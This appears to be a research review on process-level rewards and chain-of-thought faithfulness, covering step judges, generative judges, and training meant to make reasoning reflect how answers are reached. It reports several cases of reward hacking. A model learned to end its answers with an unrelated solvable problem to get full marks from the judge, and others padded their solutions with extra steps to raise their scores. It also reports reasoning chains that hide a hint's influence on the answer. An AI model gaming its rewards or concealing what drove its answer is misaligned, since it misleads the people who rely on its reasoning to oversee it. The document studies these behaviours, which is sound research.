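Cheng and colleagues also gave the model answer rewards on 800 of its 8,000 training problems, which prevented the late collapse. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

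| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5 | 39.5 |
| Step scores only | 40.3 | 49.3 |
| Right answers only | 40.6 | 48.3 |
| Step scores, plus answers on 10% of problems | 43.3 | 53.3 |

Nearly all of the larger model's gain from combining the rewards comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 with both rewards and 60.0 with either alone. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 45.9 with both and about 45.3 with either alone. The smaller model's gain doesn't depend on AMC23. Choosing the best checkpoint favours training on step scores alone, because it leaves out the later collapse.

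Li and colleagues' results suggest that an exploitable judge can still be useful alongside answer rewards. They used the same small Skywork judge that Tiwari and colleagues' model exploited, but gave right answers more weight than step scores. Their DeepSeek student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.7% to 36.7%.

Nie and colleagues use a stricter option, giving step rewards only when the outcome is right. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a similar method for programming, Posterior-GRPO, in which the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the code.

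### Judging groups of steps

He et al. merge consecutive correct steps into one "thought" and reward it once, so repeating a correct step earns nothing extra. Training on 1,800 problems raised the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 5.98 percentage points.

The judge finds errors in correct solutions by looking for places where the model flags its own mistake, with phrases such as "wait" or "I made a mistake". This makes judging easier, but the judge would miss the false date in the bridge example because the model never flags it. The method would then merge the hallucinated step with the sound ones and reward them together.

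In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score steps both individually and in consecutive groups. They report that this helps the judge assess chains in which a later step corrects an earlier mistake.

### Judges that explain their verdicts

A generative judge writes its verdicts as text instead of only producing a score, and it can explain each verdict before giving it. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used 14-billion-parameter judges of this kind to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 47.4% on six math benchmarks when the judge explained its verdicts, 44.1% when it didn't, and 43.9% when the model was trained on known correct answers.

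Generative judges didn't stop reward hacking, however. When the format was unrestricted, the model learned to end its responses with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judge gave these responses full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. Allowing only one answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

Rewarding the share of correct steps also led the model to split simple calculations into more and more steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. A single wrong step lowers the share of correct steps to 94.7% in a 19-step solution, but only to 97.4% in a 39-step one. Pham and colleagues' reward for the share of faithful steps could have the same weakness. Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps made the model put its whole solution into a single step instead.

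Rahman and colleagues also tested a rule equivalent to Gui and colleagues' method with α = 0. This rule removes the reward for wrong steps in good rollouts and the penalty for correct steps in bad ones. Without a penalty for extra steps, solutions kept getting longer and the judge marked few of their steps as wrong, so the rule had little effect. Gui and colleagues' model wrote fewer steps than the GRPO model on MATH-500, possibly because their judge gives no credit for restatements.

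The 47.4% result came from rewarding whole solutions, so it doesn't directly support rewarding individual steps. The judge checked each step, but the reward was its final verdict, and every token got the same advantage. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, the rule that adjusts the advantage of each step scored 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for this whole-solution reward.

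## Does penalising hallucinated steps make the reasoning match the process?

Penalising hallucinated steps makes a small model's reasoning agree better with the passage, but whether the model then relies more on that reasoning is largely untested. The penalty targets context faithfulness, which a model can improve without changing its process faithfulness. Researchers have improved process faithfulness by training for it directly, though their methods don't check whether the steps are true.

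### What the evaluations leave out

Nie et al., Pham et al. and Gui et al. mainly evaluate their trained models on answers and on how many reasoning steps the text supports. These scores could improve even if the models ignored their written reasoning when answering.

The closest thing to an exception is in an appendix to Nie and colleagues' paper. To find the key path, they measured how much each sentence affected the answer, before and after training. But they used this only to choose which sentences to check for hallucinations, and the paper doesn't report whether the influence of those sentences changed. The search also picks the most influential sentence even if its influence is tiny, so finding a key path doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

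### The case that it helps anyway

If a model computes its answer from its steps, more accurate steps should lead to more accurate answers. Suppose the question is how many years passed between the openings of the two bridges. A model that writes 1950 for the Oak Bridge and subtracts 1904, the year the other bridge opened, will answer 46. If training teaches it to write 1911 instead, it will get the correct answer, 7. Small models do seem to use their steps for arithmetic, since deleting a sentence from their reasoning often changes their answers.

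Accuracy and step faithfulness also rose together in Pham and colleagues' experiment. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when they added step scores to a reward based only on answers.

| Model | Faithful steps | F1, exam questions | F1, Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +11.0 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.0 | +0.4 | +3.3 |

All six F1 scores improved, with an average gain of about 1.8 points for every model, even though the smallest model's steps improved eleven times as much as the 4-billion-parameter model's. If better steps were producing the better answers, we would expect the smallest model to gain the most. But that model may be worse at turning sound steps into right answers, and F1 differences this small could be noise.

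In the same experiment, Qwen3-1.7B's F1 on the Wikipedia questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1 when it was trained on the answer reward alone, even though its steps became less faithful. Part of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

### The case that it doesn't

A model can also learn to write supported sentences while reaching its answers the same way as before. If it picks the Elm Bridge because the passage mentions that bridge first, training can correct the date its reasoning gives for the Oak Bridge without changing how it chooses.

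A step-level reward gives the same score to a model that compares the dates and one that doesn't, if both write the same text. The passage also remains in the prompt, so a model can take the answer from it without using the chain.

The reward for the answer may even weaken the connection. Suppose the model writes that the Oak Bridge opened in 1950, concludes that 46 years passed, and then answers 7, which is correct. Under Nie and colleagues' method, the false steps get −1 but the answer gets +1. If the model had answered 46, as its reasoning implied, the answer would have got −1 too. When a chain contains a mistake that changes the answer, the reward favours a correct answer that doesn't follow from the chain. Outcome-only training has the same effect. The effect should fade as hallucinated steps become rarer.

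There is also a general concern that rewarding the content of reasoning can make it less informative to anyone monitoring the model. One reply is that checking whether a source supports each step puts narrower pressure on the reasoning than rewarding it for looking good overall.

The effect of the penalty depends on how the judge treats sentences about the model itself. "I'll choose Elm because the passage mentions it first" might be an accurate account of how the model chose, but nothing in the passage supports it. A judge given only the passage could mark the sentence as hallucinated, and training would then discourage the sentence that makes the chain process-faithful.

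### What each view predicts

Truncating the reasoning chain and inserting mistakes into it could help decide between these views. The table shows both tests on a sound chain for the question of which bridge opened first.

| Test | If the model computes its answer from the steps | If it reaches its answer another way |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain before the Oak Bridge's date and ask for the answer | It is less sure of "Elm" | It is just as sure of "Elm" |
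| Change the Oak Bridge's date to 1900 and ask for the answer | It says "Oak" | It says "Elm" |

The inserted date has to change the conclusion. Changing 1911 to 1950 would tell us nothing, because both views predict "Elm".

We would need these results from before and after step-level training to learn what it does. Cuts and mistakes should affect the answers more after training if it strengthens the link between steps and answers, but no more than before if the model has only learned to write better sentences.

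The mistake test can be hard to interpret, because a model trained to stay consistent with the passage might correct the wrong date, 1900. It would then answer "Elm" because it had become better at checking the source, not because it ignored its reasoning.

### Rewarding a model for using its reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained models on the property that the step-level methods leave out. They added one of their two measures to the usual reward for the answer:

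reward = answer score + weight × (causal importance or sufficiency)

Causal importance is how much the answer changes when the reasoning chain is cut short, and sufficiency is whether another model can get the answer from the chain alone. Causal importance was measured at ten points in each chain, instead of after every token, to save computation. A weight of 1 worked best for both measures.

Each measure rose when they rewarded it, and rewarding one generally raised the other too. Final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. Three more runs with a weight of 0.8 on causal importance also ended near that accuracy, although the models learned more slowly at first. The causal-importance reward also raised both measures in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is close in size to the models that Nie and colleagues train.

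A model could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, since the second model would then have enough to solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues therefore checked the trained models with a stricter sufficiency test, which removes paraphrases of the question from the chain before the second model reads it. Sufficiency still rose, and the chains contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations, so the models hadn't just learned to repeat the question.

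A model could game the causal-importance reward by putting a lot of filler before the decisive step, because the score depends on where that step comes. The increase in sufficiency is some evidence that this didn't happen, because filler wouldn't help a second model find the answer.

Neither reward checks whether the steps are true. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient chain gets a total reward of 1 (0 + 1), the same as a right answer with an insufficient chain (1 + 0).

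Some chains that Yu and colleagues publish have this problem. In one task, the goal is to find the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained for causal importance wrote two long lists of apparently invented numbers, such as 992, 210 and 689, and answered 557. The model trained for sufficiency calculated that two possible patterns each needed 10 swaps, then concluded that the answer was −1 because the numbers were equal. These chains are more specific than the vague plans that outcome-only training produced, but they are still wrong.

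A combined reward could, in principle, address both problems. A judge would check each step against the passage, and a truncation test would check that the model uses the steps. Yu and colleagues didn't check whether a source supported the steps, and Nie and colleagues didn't reward the model for depending on the chain.

### A few dozen expert examples

Yu and colleagues had similar success without changing the reward. They first trained the model on reasoning chains that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote as if teaching a student. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning, averaged over the eight tasks they tried this on.

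| Expert examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples helped, but increasing the number from 64 to 512 did not raise causal importance any further. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. On one matrix task, the model went from restating the instructions to writing out the matrix after each operation.

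The examples may work because they teach a method that the model can't carry out without writing out the steps. If it can't perform five matrix operations internally, it has to rely on the intermediate matrices it writes. The rewards for causal importance and sufficiency don't show the model how to do the task, and they didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks where it started near zero.

This may not carry over to questions about a passage. If a model can find the answer in one sentence of the passage, learning to write out the steps doesn't force it to use them. Distilled small models have also been trained on many expert chains already, so a few dozen more might have less effect.

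### Training a chain to predict other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain if it helps a reader predict how the model would answer a different version of the question. In their main experiments, the versions differ by a hint. The method works like this:

1. The model answers a question with the hint and again without it.
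2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, the chain and the answer from the version with the hint. It predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the original model rewrites its chain to be open about the hint's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a chain from which the simulator predicts correctly.
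5. Training makes the faithful chains more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

Suppose a hint about a professor's opinion changes the model's answer to the bridge question from "Elm" to "Oak". If its chain swaps the two dates to justify "Oak", the simulator will wrongly predict "Oak" for the version without the hint, and the chain fails. A chain passes if it says that the dates favour Elm but that the model is deferring to the professor. Hase and Potts don't penalise the deference, so the final answer can remain wrong. A model can't pass by always saying it followed the hint, because the simulator will then predict wrongly when the hint made no difference.

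The training worked well on hints. Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a hint had influenced gpt-oss-120b on a set of logical inference problems. After training, it detected 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. The model's accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 points.

The smallest model they trained was Qwen3-4B. They scored it by the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected, and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identified as uninfluenced. On kinds of hint that weren't in the training data, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 35% to 61%. Qwen3-235B, which is nearly 60 times larger, started at the same score and reached 70%.

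For hints that argued against an answer instead of for one, however, Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also tried more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. Predictions then improved by only about 2 points, and on two of four datasets they improved because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its chains became more informative. Training on hints didn't help with these changes.

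Hint training therefore teaches a model to disclose certain influences, which is narrower than making its reasoning match its process in general. Hase and Potts didn't test a passage-based version, which might change a date in the passage and reward reasoning chains that let a reader predict whether the answer would change.

*Position* makes a broader case for training of this kind. Ordinary training scores each output separately, but faithfulness is a relationship between a model's outputs on different inputs. The proposal is to score several outputs together and maximise

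ordinary objective + λ × average consistency score

where λ sets how much consistency matters. The consistency score is 0 if the outputs fit together and −1 if they don't. If a chain presents the bridges' opening years as decisive but swapping them leaves the answer unchanged, for example, the pair scores −1.

One objection is that this only moves the difficulty to deciding which outputs count as consistent. *Position* replies that recognising an inconsistency is much easier than producing consistent behaviour, so language models can serve as judges. A more practical problem is that a model that always says "I don't know" is consistent but useless, so the proposal keeps the ordinary objective alongside the consistency score. The paper leaves open how much this training would reduce accuracy.

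### Do the steps that look important matter to the model?

Process reward models score steps from their text, but the text may not show which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares how important each step looks with how important it is, mostly for Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics.

The researchers generated 50 continuations from each point in a chain and measured the share that reached the model's original answer. A step's importance is the change in this share when the step is added. They called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. In one chain, the model began two steps by wondering whether there was a mistake. One step had no effect, while the other led the model to a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

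Only 1.8% of steps were consequential with the model's thinking mode off, and even fewer were with it on. Language models without special training were poor at finding these steps. The researchers then fine-tuned models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, close to the best that the noisy measurements allowed. In chains that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% were, although about 72% was achievable.

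Judges may succeed on wrong answers partly by picking the sentence that states the final answer, since these chains often change course there. Right answers are harder to judge, and the step-level methods use their judges on these chains to decide which sentences to reward.

However, a step can be necessary without being consequential in this sense. Suppose Qwen3-1.7B always writes "The Oak Bridge opened in 1911" after giving the Elm Bridge's date. Adding that sentence changes nothing, because every continuation would have included it. But replacing 1911 with 1900 could change the answer. Because of this difference, which the paper acknowledges, the 1.8% figure doesn't mean that the other 98.2% of steps are unnecessary.

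The researchers also tested Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that Nie and colleagues train, on 100 moral questions with thinking mode enabled. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. The hint often seems to have determined the answer before the reasoning began.

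These findings don't undermine a judge that only checks whether a passage supports each sentence, because that check doesn't depend on how much the sentence influenced the answer. But such a judge can't direct the reward towards the sentences that produced the answer.
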